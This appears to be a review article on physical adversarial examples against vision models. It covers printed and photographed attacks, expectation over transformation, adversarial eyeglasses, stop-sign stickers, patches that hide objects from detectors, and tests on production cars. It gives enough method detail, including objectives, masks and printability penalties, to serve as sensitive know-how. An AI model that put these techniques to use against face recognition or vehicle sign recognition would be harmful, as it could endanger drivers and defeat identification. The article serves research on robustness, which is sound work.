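| Attack | Accuracy, adversarial files | Accuracy, clean photographs | Accuracy, adversarial photographs | Destruction rate | Destruction rate, confident mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
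| FGSM | 36.3% | 79.8% | 36.4% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| Iterated | 28.4% | 72.9% | 49.0% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Least-likely class | 1.0% | 71.1% | 60.0% | 72.2% | 87.5% |

FGSM was the weakest attack when the network was given the image files directly, but the strongest after the images were printed and photographed. The least-likely-class attack fooled the network on 99% of the files, but most of those images no longer fooled it once photographed. The destruction rates are not strictly comparable, because each attack succeeded on a different set of pictures and FGSM may have succeeded only on the easy ones. But the drop in accuracy from clean to adversarial photographs ranks the attacks in the same order: 43 percentage points for FGSM, 24 for the iterated attack and 11 for the least-likely-class attack.

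Smaller changes survived less well. The destruction rate for FGSM rose to 33.3% at ε = 8, 46.7% at ε = 4 and 61.1% at ε = 2. With the least-likely-class attack at ε = 4, accuracy was 75.8% on the adversarial photographs and 76.8% on the clean ones, so the attack had almost no effect. Differences of a few points mean little with batches this small, because accuracy on clean photographs ranged from 63.7% to 79.8% across the twelve random batches.

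Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the iterated attacks survived printing and photographing less well because their perturbations are subtler. FGSM moves nearly every pixel value by the full budget, whereas an iterated attack may push a value up in some rounds and down in others. After ten steps of size 1, a value that went up six times and down four times is only 2 away from where it began. In one example with a budget of 32, the least-likely-class attack changed no value by more than 28. The pattern is better tailored to the network, but it relies on small differences between pixel values, which a printer and a camera do not preserve. This explanation is plausible, though the experiment did not test it separately from other differences between the attacks.

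Choosing only confident mistakes lowered FGSM's destruction rate from 12.5% to 5.1% but raised the iterated attack's from 40.4% to 60.0%. Kurakin and colleagues think that iterated attacks often reach very high confidence by fitting the perturbation closely to the exact pixels of the file. If so, high confidence on screen is partly a sign that the perturbation is delicate, and an attacker who chooses iterated examples by their on-screen confidence could end up with the ones least likely to work on paper.

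### Which distortions do the damage

Printing and photographing a picture changes it in several ways at once. To separate these effects, Kurakin and colleagues applied simpler transformations by computer to 1,000 pictures attacked with ε = 16.

Changing the brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of the FGSM and iterated attacks and fewer than 20% of the least-likely-class ones, even though the brightness changes went up to 30 steps, almost twice the most an attack could change a pixel. This makes sense because adding the same amount to every pixel preserves the perturbation, except where values hit the ends of the scale. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80% or 90% of the iterated attacks, but no transformation undid every attack. Blur replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, so a rise in one pixel can cancel a fall in the next.

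Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) also studied JPEG compression at about the same time. In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, they kept the compression fixed and varied the size of the FGSM perturbation. OverFeat, the network they tested, gave its top label an average probability of about 0.6 on clean ImageNet pictures. A perturbation of one brightness step cut that label's probability to below 0.15, and compression brought it back to just over 0.4. With perturbations of 5 or 10 steps, compression made almost no difference.

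Dziugaite and colleagues also checked whether any disturbance of the same size would work as well as compression. They took the changes that compression had made to each picture, shuffled them among the pixels and added them to the adversarial picture. This did not restore the right label. Compression seems to remove small perturbations because of the particular details it discards, but the researchers say they do not yet understand why.

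In contrast, Graese, Rozsa and Boult (2016) argued in *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks* that for reading text, adversarial examples are "an academic curiosity, not a security threat". They studied handwritten digits, such as those in the amount on a cheque. They printed and scanned an image to see how scanning changes it, then simulated those changes with a one-pixel shift, noise, blur and a slight crop. Together these restored the correct label for 79.7% of digits perturbed with FGSM. Converting each digit to pure black and white restored it for 99.2%.

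The two results conflict less than they seem to. Graese and colleagues used digits for which the attack had raised ε only until the label changed, so each digit was barely over the decision boundary and a slight disturbance could push it back. Kurakin and colleagues used a fixed budget, which could carry a picture well past the boundary. Black-and-white conversion also suits digits better than photographs. Digit pixels are nearly all black or white to begin with, so a background pixel that an attack has raised from 0 to 51 returns to 0, whereas a photograph would lose most of its content. Neither experiment tried an attack designed to survive scanning or photography, so neither can show that these processes protect a classifier.

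### The phone app and the limits of the experiment

In the main experiment, the attacker had the network's weights. Kurakin and colleagues also tried a black-box attack on the TensorFlow camera demo, a phone app that classifies whatever the camera sees and that used a different model from the one they had attacked. The app labelled printouts of clean pictures correctly and adversarial ones wrongly. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) reproduces one case, in which a printed picture of a washer is labelled "safe". Kurakin and colleagues repeated the demonstration live at GeekPwn 2016, a hacking contest. The demonstration showed that printed examples can transfer to another model, but they gave no success rate, so it is unclear how often this would happen.

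The experiment left out much of what a real attacker would face. The prints were flat, the camera faced the page almost straight on, and the lighting was ordinary indoor light. The attack also changed the whole picture, including the background, which someone disguising a real object usually cannot alter. However, the attacks made no allowance for printing, and Kurakin and colleagues expected later attacks to do better by modelling the physical process while constructing the example.

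### Other printers and other attacks

Later tests confirmed that printing weakens attacks, but by very different amounts. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), adversarial patches added digitally to the image lowered the average confidence of object detectors from 0.97 to 0.66. Printed as stickers, they lowered it only to 0.90. On average, 99.34% of the pixels differed between a patch and its printed copy, although this figure does not measure the size of the differences.

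Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, printed blank ballot bubbles with faint noise meant to make a classifier read them as filled in. They attacked six models that they had trained themselves, none of them from a real voting machine. With a version of PGD and a budget of 16/255, all six misread every one of 500 blank bubbles on screen. After printing and scanning, the results ranged from complete success to complete failure:

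| Model | Accuracy on screen | Accuracy after printing and scanning |
|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 0% | 0% |
| CaiT (vision transformer) | 0% | 13.6% |
| Twins (vision transformer) | 0% | 84.4% |
| ResNet-20 | 0% | 96.2% |
| VGG-16 | 0% | 100% |
| Three-layer convolutional network | 0% | 100% |

Their laser printer had only black toner and imitated grey with patterns of dots, so it reproduced faint shading poorly. The scans also went through a second network that removed printing noise before classification, and the attack did not account for that network. The 100% figures are therefore better evidence about this attack than about the two models.

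How well an adversarial image survives printing also depends on the attack used to make it. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) printed and scanned 144,000 adversarial bubbles made with six attacks. On screen, the L∞ and L2 attacks reduced VGG-16 to 0% accuracy, while an attack limited by L1 distance, the sum of all the changes, left it at 50.0%. On paper, the L1 attack was the strongest of the three. VGG-16 scored 70.8% against it, compared with 94.6% against the L2 attack and 100% against the L∞ attack.

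Kamal and colleagues used three measures to compare the printed noise with the digital noise, but how faithfully the printer copied an attack didn't predict whether it would succeed on paper. For now, printing an attack seems to be the only reliable way to find out how well it works on paper.

### Putting the printer inside the attack

Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, printed the images during the attack itself. They followed the set-up of Kurakin and colleagues, using a Canon colour laser printer, an iPhone 13 Pro and a ResNet-50 network.

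The difficulty is that PGD needs a gradient, and nobody can differentiate a printer. Let $d$ stand for everything that happens between the file and the cropped photograph. Xu and colleagues write the photograph as the file plus an error $C$:

$$d(x+\delta) = (x+\delta) + C$$

They measure $C$ by printing and photographing the picture, then treat it as a constant when they compute the gradient. This is called a straight-through estimator. In each round, they print the current picture, photograph it, find whether each pixel value in the photograph should increase or decrease to raise the loss, and change the same pixel in the file in that direction.

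For example, a pixel with the value 120 in the file might come out as 105 in the photograph, so $C$ is −15. The network's gradient at 105 is positive, which means a brighter pixel would raise the loss, so the attacker changes the file to 121 and prints it again. The method only requires that brightening a pixel in the file also brightens it in the photograph, so it doesn't need to predict what the new photograph will look like.

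The experiment used 113 printed sheets, each showing the same six pictures. One sheet was clean, and there were fourteen for each of the eight combinations of budget and method (with or without the printer in the loop). Each set of fourteen covered PGD's random starting point, its twelve steps and one FGSM attack. ResNet-50 labelled five of the six clean pictures correctly, both on screen and in the photograph. The table shows how many it still labelled correctly in photographs of the attacked pictures.

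| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ignoring the printer | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| FGSM, using the photograph | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| PGD, ignoring the printer | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| PGD, using the photograph | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary PGD reduced the score to zero on screen at every budget, but two or three pictures were classified correctly again when photographed. PGD with the printer in the loop left none correct in the photographs at ε = 4, where the change is very hard to see. At ε = 16 it needed only five rounds. The pictures it produced were specialised for paper, and at ε = 4 the network still labelled three of the six correctly when given the files directly.

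In the 2016 experiment, the iterated attacks refined their perturbations for the digital file, and photographing the printed images removed that refinement. Extra steps help when the attack refines the perturbations for the photograph instead, so iteration itself was probably not why the attacks were weak when printed.

The evidence is thin, however. Six pictures can show that such attacks are possible but cannot give a useful success rate. Each of the 113 printouts was photographed only once, so the experiment does not show whether a second photograph from a slightly different position would also fool the network. The attacker also needs the model's weights and a camera and printer like the ones in the final attack. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their physical attack raised the loss much less than the digital one. They attribute this to imperfect cropping, which pairs a pixel in the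 file with the wrong pixel in the photograph, and to the narrower range of colours in print.

They also tried the method in CARLA, a driving simulator whose graphics engine took the place of the printer and camera. The attack altered a rectangular picture placed in each of 20 street scenes. With an unaltered painting in the rectangle, an object detector's average precision at finding vehicles and pedestrians was 43.3%. Changes of at most 8/255 to the painting cut this to 4.2%. An attack that ignored the graphics engine lowered precision only to 38.7%, even with no limit on how much it could change the picture, while one that accounted for the engine lowered it to 33.2% with changes of at most 2/255. These figures probably overstate how well the attack would work in the physical world, because a simulator can render the same scene again exactly, which no printer or hand-held phone can do.

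## How attacks are built to survive distance, angle and light

Xu and colleagues had the printer in the loop, so they could fit a perturbation to one page seen from one camera position. Someone who alters a road sign or a pair of glasses doesn't know where the camera will be, so one pattern has to work from many distances and angles and in different light. The usual solution is to simulate many views while building the perturbation and optimise for the average result. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues called this expectation over transformation (EOT) in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017).

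### Optimising for the average view

Suppose a classifier scores a strip of four pixels by multiplying them by the weights (5, −4, 1, −1) and adding the results to a constant. A positive score means "turtle" and a negative one means "rifle". The unaltered strip looks the same either way up and scores 0.5. The attacker can change each pixel by 0.1, and the camera may capture the strip upright or upside down, which reverses the order of the pixels.

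An attack on the upright view alone uses the signs of the weights to change the pixels by (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1, +0.1). The upright score falls to −0.6, which means "rifle". But when the strip is upside down, the same changes line up with different weights and raise the score to 1.6. The attack therefore leaves the average score over the two views unchanged at 0.5.

The gradient for the upside-down view is the list of weights in reverse, (−1, 1, −4, 5), and the average of the two gradients is (2, −1.5, −1.5, 2). An attack based on the signs of this average changes the pixels by (−0.1, +0.1, +0.1, −0.1), which makes the score −0.2 in both orientations. This attack is weaker on the upright view than the first one, but it works on both views.

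EOT does the same with a neural network and a much larger range of views:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution $T$ of transformations, such as rotations, changes of distance and brightness, and camera noise, each with its own range.
2. The program draws a batch of transformations at random and applies each one to the current picture $x'$.
3. For each transformed copy, it computes how the original pixels of $x'$ should change to make the target class more likely. This requires a gradient through the transformation as well as the network.
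4. It averages these gradients, takes a small step, and starts again with a new batch.

The quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[\log P\big(y' \mid t(x')\big) - \lambda\, d\big(t(x'),\,t(x)\big)\Big]$$

where $x$ is the original picture, $y'$ the target class, and $\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}$ the average over transformations $t$ from the distribution. The second term penalises visible changes, and λ sets how heavily. The distance $d$ compares the two pictures after the transformation, so the penalty applies to what the camera would see. Athalye and colleagues measured it in a colour space where distances roughly match the differences people perceive.

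For a solid object, the attacker changes only its surface colours. The transformation is a program that renders the object from a random position. Once the position is fixed, each pixel in the rendered image is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant, so the gradient is easy to compute.

### The turtle and the baseball

Athalye and colleagues first tested EOT in simulation on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, each with a random target class. They applied 1,000 random combinations of rotation, scaling, shifting, brightness and noise to each picture. On average, Inception v3 gave the target label to 96.4% of the resulting views and the correct label to 0.9%, compared with 70.0% correct for the unaltered pictures. In simulations of ten 3D objects with twenty targets each, the average success rate was 83.4%, but it varied a lot between objects and targets.

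They then made two objects with a colour 3D printer. The printer reproduced colours inaccurately and inconsistently, so they added random colour errors to the transformations. They also added camera noise and a wider range of lighting. The network labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. The table shows how it labelled 100 photographs of each altered object.

| Object | Target class | Labelled as target | Another wrong label | Correct label |
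|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | Rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | Espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

Many of the other wrong labels were close to the target. After "rifle", the turtle's most common labels were "revolver" and "holster".

The turtle shows that a physical object can stay adversarial from nearly any side, which the flat prints of 2016 could not show. But the evidence comes from only two objects and one network, whose weights the attackers had. EOT also gives no guarantee outside the chosen distribution of transformations, which for the turtle included any rotation but only a narrow range of camera distances, from 2.5 to 3.0 units in the simulation.

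Widening the distribution generally requires a larger perturbation, because the perturbation must survive more kinds of change. At the extreme, no perturbation can survive a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value. The same averaging is also effective against defences that randomly transform their input.

### Where the changes may go and which colours will print

An attacker must also be able to make the perturbation physically, which averaging over views does not ensure. *Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016), which predates EOT, dealt with this problem in an attack on face recognition. On a computer, changing pixels anywhere on the face by an average of 1.7 fooled a network every time. But printing and scanning a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, and nobody can recolour a real face precisely enough to make such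 small changes.

One attack used a mask to restrict its changes to an area shaped like a pair of eyeglass frames, which covered about 6.5% of the picture. Within the frames, the colours could change as much as the attack required.

They also penalised sharp jumps between neighbouring pixels, which cameras capture badly and which look unnatural. The penalty is the total variation of the perturbation $r$:

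$$TV(r)=\sum_{i,j}\sqrt{(r_{i,j}-r_{i+1,j})^2+(r_{i,j}-r_{i,j+1})^2}$$

For a single row of pixels, total variation is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row with the values 0, 1, 0, 1 scores 3, while a row that rises gradually from 0 to 1 scores 1.

Another penalty, the non-printability score, discourages colours that the printer cannot produce. For a colour $\hat p$ and a set $P$ of printable colours, it is

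$$NPS(\hat p)=\prod_{p\in P}|\hat p-p|$$

If a printer could produce only two greys, 0.2 and 0.8, a pixel of 0.2 would score 0, because one of the factors is zero. A pixel of 0.5 would score 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and a white pixel of 1.0 would score 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The score for the whole perturbation is the sum over its pixels.

The attack minimises the two penalties together with the classification loss, which it sums over many photographs of the wearer so that the pattern doesn't depend on one pose or expression. It also shifts and turns the frames slightly in each round, since real glasses move on the face.

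Three of the researchers wore the printed frames to test them on two networks they had trained, one to recognise 10 people and the other to recognise 143. A dodging attack succeeds if the network mistakes the wearer for anyone else, while an impersonation succeeds only if the network identifies the wearer as a particular person, whom the researchers chose at random. In the last column, an impersonation counts only if the network's confidence exceeds a threshold (0.85 for the smaller network and 0.90 for the larger), as a real system might require.

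| Network | Wearer | Dodging | Impersonation | Impersonation with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | A | 100% | 87.9% | 48.5% |
| 10 people | B | 97.2% | 88.0% | 75.0% |
| 10 people | C | 80.0% | 16.1% | 0% |
| 143 people | A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | B | 100% | 16.2% | 0% |
| 143 people | C | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Dodging worked for everyone, but the success of impersonation depended heavily on who was impersonating whom. Wearer C needed larger frames, covering 10% of the picture, to get any result against the smaller network. Sharif and colleagues suspect this was because C was the only person with glasses in that network's training pictures, so glasses of any kind made the network more likely to identify the wearer as C.

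The people wearing the frames stood at a fixed distance, with neutral expressions, in a room without outside windows. The frames worked despite small changes of pose, but the experiment gives little evidence of how they would perform at other distances or in other light.

### Stickers on a stop sign

Distance matters more for road signs, because a sign grows in the picture as a car approaches. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, thought that simulated transformations alone might miss some physical effects. They averaged over real photographs of a sign, taken from different distances and angles and in different light, as well as over artificial crops and brightness changes. Their attack minimises

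$$\lambda\,\|M\delta\|_p + NPS + \mathbb{E}_{x_i}\Big[J\big(f(x_i+T_i(M\delta)),\,y'\big)\Big]$$

The mask $M$ is a grid with ones where the perturbation δ may go and zeros elsewhere. $T_i$ turns and scales the perturbation to match the sign in photograph $x_i$. The loss $J$ is low when the classifier $f$ outputs the target class $y'$. The first term limits the size of the perturbation, and the second is the printability penalty from the eyeglass attack.

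The researchers tried a poster covering the whole sign and two sets of stickers, one resembling graffiti and the other a few black and white blocks. The stickers were visible but meant to pass for ordinary vandalism. Each design was meant to make the classifier read the sign as a speed-limit sign. The researchers tested every design from fifteen fixed positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60° to the side, and retested some with a phone camera on a car moving at up to 20 miles per hour.

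| Design | Classifier | Fixed positions | Moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | US signs | 100% | 100% |
| Graffiti stickers | US signs | 66.7% | not tested |
| Block stickers | US signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Block stickers | German signs, with US stop signs added | 80% | 87.5% |

The 80% success rate represents twelve successes from only fifteen positions, and some were narrow. From 5 feet away at 45°, the US classifier gave the block stickers' target a probability of 37% and "stop" 31%. The graffiti stickers failed five times, always from 10 feet or closer, so a nearby camera was not necessarily easier to fool.

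In these tests the researchers cropped every picture by hand so that the sign sat where the attack was designed to work. When they cropped the pictures partly at random, the rate at which the block stickers produced the attacker's chosen label fell to 70% on the US classifier and 60% on the other. The classifiers still gave a wrong label in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively, so careful cropping mainly helped the attacker control which wrong label they gave.

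*The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) changes both the mask and how the pattern is made. The mask follows the edge of the sign and leaves the number or arrow uncovered, because drivers look there first. A separate network learns to generate a pattern that matches the sign's colour and texture. The paper reports success rates of up to 90%.

### Patches that people can see

The stop-sign stickers already far exceeded the tiny limits on pixel changes used for digital images. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) dropped the requirement that an attack be subtle. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that replaces part of the scene. The attacker may use any colours inside it, and the only limit is its size.

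The earlier attacks fitted a perturbation to a particular face or sign. A patch should work in any scene, so the average also covers the scenes:

$$\max_{q}\;\mathbb{E}_{t,\,l,\,x}\Big[\log P\big(y'\mid A(q,t,l,x)\big)\Big]$$

The operator $A$ applies a random rotation and scaling $t$ to the patch $q$ and places it at a random location $l$ in a random picture $x$. Because the background keeps changing during the optimisation, the resulting patch does not depend on a particular scene, so one person could make a patch for others to print and use.

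In the best-known demonstration, the network VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. Placing an adversarial patch beside the banana changed the label to "toaster" with 99% confidence. A picture of a real toaster, the same size as the patch, worked much less well. Brown and colleagues think the patch works because each training picture has only one correct label, even if it shows several things, so the network learns to pick out the most prominent item. An attacker can then make a patch more prominent than any real object.

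The researchers built the patch for five networks at once. In simulation, patches made for four networks also worked on a fifth if they were large enough. In another company's phone app, the printed patch worked only when it filled a large part of the picture. The researchers had left out the printability penalty, which may partly explain this.

A defence that resists changes of 8/255 to every pixel is not guaranteed to resist a patch, because a patch can change a few pixels by any amount. Brown and colleagues argue that attackers may not care whether people notice a patch, since many systems run without anyone checking their inputs.

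### Hiding an object from a detector

A classifier gives one label to a whole picture, but a car or surveillance camera usually needs an object detector, which finds each object and draws a labelled box around it. The first adversarial stop signs did not fool detectors, according to *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017).

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, adapted their attack to YOLO v2, which divides a picture into 361 cells and proposes five boxes for each. Every one of these 1,805 boxes comes with a probability for each of 80 classes. Suppressing 1,804 of them achieves nothing if the last one still contains a confident "stop sign". The attack therefore minimises the highest probability of a stop sign in any box:

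$$J_d(x)=\max_{s,b}\;P(s,\,b,\,\text{stop sign})$$

where $s$ is a cell and $b$ a box. When this maximum falls below the detection threshold, the sign disappears from the output.

In early trials, the perturbations stopped working when the sign moved to another part of the picture. The researchers think this happened because a detector also uses the surroundings. They added random positions and rotations to the optimisation. They also replaced the penalty on the size of the change with a total variation penalty, because the original gave pixelated patterns that lost their effect at a distance.

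The table shows the share of video frames in which the detector found no stop sign as a camera approached from 30 feet. The researchers did not use Faster R-CNN, a detector of a different design, to build the attack.

| Setting | YOLO v2, poster | YOLO v2, stickers | Faster R-CNN, poster | Faster R-CNN, stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors | 85.6% | 85.0% | 85.9% | 58.9% |
| Outdoors | 72.5% | 63.5% | 40.2% | 18.9% |

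These figures somewhat favour the attacker. They count every frame without a detection, including any in which the detector would have missed an ordinary sign. Faster R-CNN also reported only objects with at least 80% confidence, which makes a sign easier to hide. Even so, the stickers had little effect on it outdoors.

The researchers also tried the reverse, a sticker that makes a detector report a stop sign where there is none. Copies on a wall and a cupboard caused false detections in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video.

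### Fine detail, reconstructed scenes and weather

*AdvScene* (2026) reports that EOT, masks and the two penalties are still the common tools. A few recent papers change how the attack handles distance or where the simulated views come from.

*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) addresses the loss of detail with distance. A chessboard of black and white pixels turns into even grey when the camera is too far away to separate them, while larger blocks survive. Penalising total variation, the differences between neighbouring pixels, favours gradual shading but does not produce such blocks. The attack therefore groups the patch's pixels into areas of uniform colour and adjusts the colours and boundaries of these areas during optimisation.

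On a computer, their best patch lowered the average precision of YOLO v2 at finding people from 100% to 16.3%, while an older patch lowered it to 25.0%. Grouping the pixels only after the optimisation gave 30.6%, so the grouping has to be part of the optimisation. But the comparison rests on single patches, and results can vary between patches for unclear reasons. For example, the older method gave 44.6% without its printability penalty, although that penalty should hardly matter on a computer.

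In physical tests, Bagley and colleagues showed the patches on a screen in front of life-sized cardboard figures, so that each patch had the same position and lighting. From 2 to 9 metres, and at angles of up to 45° to the side, the new patches usually worked better than the older one. All the patches tended to weaken with distance, but not steadily. When real people held them, both kinds failed in most of the shifted and rotated positions. Overall, the new method brings a modest improvement.

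*R-PGA* (2026) uses photographs to reconstruct a scene as a large set of soft, coloured blobs, a technique called 3D Gaussian splatting. The attacker can then render the scene from new viewpoints and still compute gradients through the rendering, which avoids having to choose between simulated transformations and real photographs.

Simulating more conditions does not always strengthen an attack. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) tried to hide cars from a detector that uses aerial images. Adding simulated weather to the transformations did not reliably improve the patches and sometimes made them worse. This fits the earlier finding that a wider distribution of transformations makes the attacker's task harder.

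In simulation, the most effective placement was strips laid around the car without touching it, which reduced the detector's confidence that an object was present by 85.5%. In physical tests outdoors, a patch on the roof worked better. Woo and Lee attribute this to the roof patch being consistently visible from above.

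## Whether the attacks work on deployed systems

Most of the attacks described so far targeted research models that the attackers could inspect. A production car is harder to attack because its maker keeps the model secret. Its camera also sees each sign many times as the car approaches, so a pattern that works in one frame may have no effect overall. Since 2017, researchers have argued about whether printed attacks matter under these conditions and whether a real attacker would bother with them.

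### The moving camera

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued that movement alone would defeat printed attacks. A perturbation that hides a stop sign at one distance may fail when the car is a little closer, because the camera captures a different pattern of pixels. The car could take a majority vote over its recent frames and still stop.

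In one test, researchers altered 100 photographs of stop signs to fool the YOLO detector, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints. At 0.5 metres, YOLO found 65% of the clean signs but only 29% of those altered with the iterated attack. At 1.5 metres, it found 28% of the clean signs and 27% of the altered ones, so the attack had almost no effect. But YOLO was missing most clean signs at that distance, which left few detections for the attack to prevent.

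Some attacks worked better from further away. Lu and colleagues also made FGSM examples for a separate sign classifier and showed them to YOLO. It found 47% of these at 0.5 metres, compared with 67% of the clean signs, and 7% at 1.5 metres, compared with 30%. Lu and colleagues think the patterns made for the classifier were coarser and so stayed visible from further away. They also fixed printed, altered signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times. The detector rarely misread the altered signs. In one case it reported a sports ball for two frames and a stop sign in all the other frames.

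The researchers had not optimised any of these attacks for more than one view. They ended by asking whether anyone could build an example that works from most positions. OpenAI responded with a picture of a cat that a classifier mislabelled at many scales and angles, and the 3D-printed turtle also fooled a classifier from many sides. But both attacks were on classifiers, and a car needs a detector, which locates objects as well as labelling them.

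Three of the four researchers soon produced a counterexample. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) optimised patterns to cover a whole stop sign, using frames from twelve videos in which a camera approached a sign. They tested three patterns on the Faster R-CNN detector, first by inserting them into videos digitally and then by sticking prints to a real sign. The table shows how often the detector still found the sign.

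| Pattern | Inserted by computer | Printed | Clean sign nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 of 110 frames | 65% | 58% |
| Second | 10 of 110 frames | 43% | 48% |
| Third, the most extreme | 1 of 40 frames | 37% | 74% |

Only the third pattern clearly worked in print. The table probably understates the attacks somewhat, because the clean sign was smaller than the altered one and so harder to find. Patterns confined to a small part of the sign mostly failed, although Eykholt and colleagues got stickers to work against YOLO the following year. Printed attacks can therefore work when the camera is moving, but they seem to need large, visible patterns.

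### Easier ways to attack

An attacker who can accept a visible pattern has simpler options. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, pointed out that anyone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing ones anyway. The researchers also argued that an impostor at a guarded checkpoint would prefer a good prosthetic disguise to the printed glasses that fool face recognition, because the disguise could fool the guard as well.

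In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product that someone could attack only with a change too small to notice, and they found no compelling example. The malicious attacks they did find were cruder. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing matches crop the picture or film a television screen to get past copyright filters, and their viewers don't mind. Spammers compose images from scratch to get their message past filters. Neither group has any reason to limit itself to slight changes.

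Robustness to slight changes may not protect a system against larger ones. Gilmer and colleagues tested a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained on handwritten digits to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel (an L∞ limit). The network had withstood many attacks within that limit, but its accuracy fell to 0% when the attack could change background pixels by any amount and no other pixels. Gilmer and colleagues also drew a line across the digit at a random angle, without using the model's weights, and needed a median of six tries to cause an error.

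Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, added a defence of work on small perturbations. He considered it useful basic research when it reveals how networks fail, even if any benefit to security comes later. Small perturbations also make testing easy, because a picture that has barely changed keeps its label and a tester can score a model on new inputs without asking people to label them. The hope in 2014 was that a solution to this simple problem would carry over to harder ones, but the paper concedes that the best solutions so far had not.

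Goodfellow also argued that the number of errors matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and transfer them to other models. Small-perturbation attacks do well on all three criteria. The objection that easier attacks exist therefore weakens the stop sign example as a reason to build defences against tiny changes, but it does not make such changes less useful for measuring a model's worst case.

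### Four production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's sign recognition, using altered speed-limit signs. Two later papers each tested only one commercial model. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024). They agreed with the manufacturers not to say which four, but all come from a list of five: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson.

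Wang and colleagues chose the three published hiding attacks that had already transferred between research models in physical tests. The attacks came from Eykholt and colleagues (2018), Zhao and colleagues (2019) and Jia and colleagues (2022). None had public code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt them with advice from the attacks' designers. They made each attack using two research detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and hoped that it would transfer to the cars.

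The researchers tested the printed signs on the roof of a parking structure, on sunny afternoons, at 5 miles per hour. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed-limit signs, with one car recognising both, which gives five pairs of car and sign type. Testing each pair with the six versions of the attacks gave 30 combinations, and they drove each one three times. An attack succeeded if the dashboard failed to show a stop sign before the car passed it, or a speed-limit sign as the car passed it. Every car recognised the clean signs of the types it supports.

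| Attack | Made on | Transfer rate in the original paper | Car 2, stop sign | The other four pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | YOLO v5 | 18.9% | 0 of 3 | 0 of 12 |
| Eykholt and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | 18.9% | 3 of 3 | 0 of 12 |
| Zhao and colleagues | YOLO v5 | 46.1% | 3 of 3 | 0 of 12 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | 46.1% | 0 of 3 | 0 of 12 |
| Jia and colleagues | YOLO v5 | 89.8% | 0 of 3 | 0 of 12 |
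| Jia and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | 89.8% | 0 of 3 | 0 of 12 |

Overall, the attacks succeeded in 6.67% of tests, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The attack with the best published record failed on every car, although its paper reported success against an unnamed commercial vehicle. But two attacks fooled Car 2 every time, so a popular production car can be easier to fool than the research models in the original tests. Wang and colleagues could not find out why, and reported the problem to the manufacturer.

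Three drives per combination are too few to measure a success rate precisely. An attack that works 60% of the time has about a 6% chance of failing on all three. Wang and colleagues think more drives would have changed little, because the results never varied within a combination. The overall pattern is more certain than any single zero in the table, because the attacks failed on all three drives in 28 of the 30 combinations.

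### How a car's memory changes the result

Wang and colleagues noticed that some cars went on displaying a sign after it had disappeared. To test this, they parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute and then drove past the sign's location. Cars 2, 3 and 4 retained the sign after 60 seconds and dropped it only after passing that location. Car 1 did not retain it for even 20 seconds.

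Such a memory makes hiding a sign much harder, because a single detection during the approach is enough for the car to store it. It makes a fake sign easier to plant for the same reason. Suppose the approach consists of $m$ moments, each long enough for the car to store a sign. If an attack hides a real sign at moment $j$ with probability $h_j$, or makes a fake one appear with probability $a_j$, its chances over the whole approach are

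$$P_{\text{hide}}=\prod_{j=1}^{m}h_j, \qquad P_{\text{appear}}=1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-a_j)$$

If an attack has a 50% chance of working at each of five moments, it hides a real sign only 3.1% of the time, because it must work at all five, but it makes a fake sign appear 96.9% of the time, because it needs to work only once. Earlier papers usually averaged the success rate over frames, which would give 50% in both cases.

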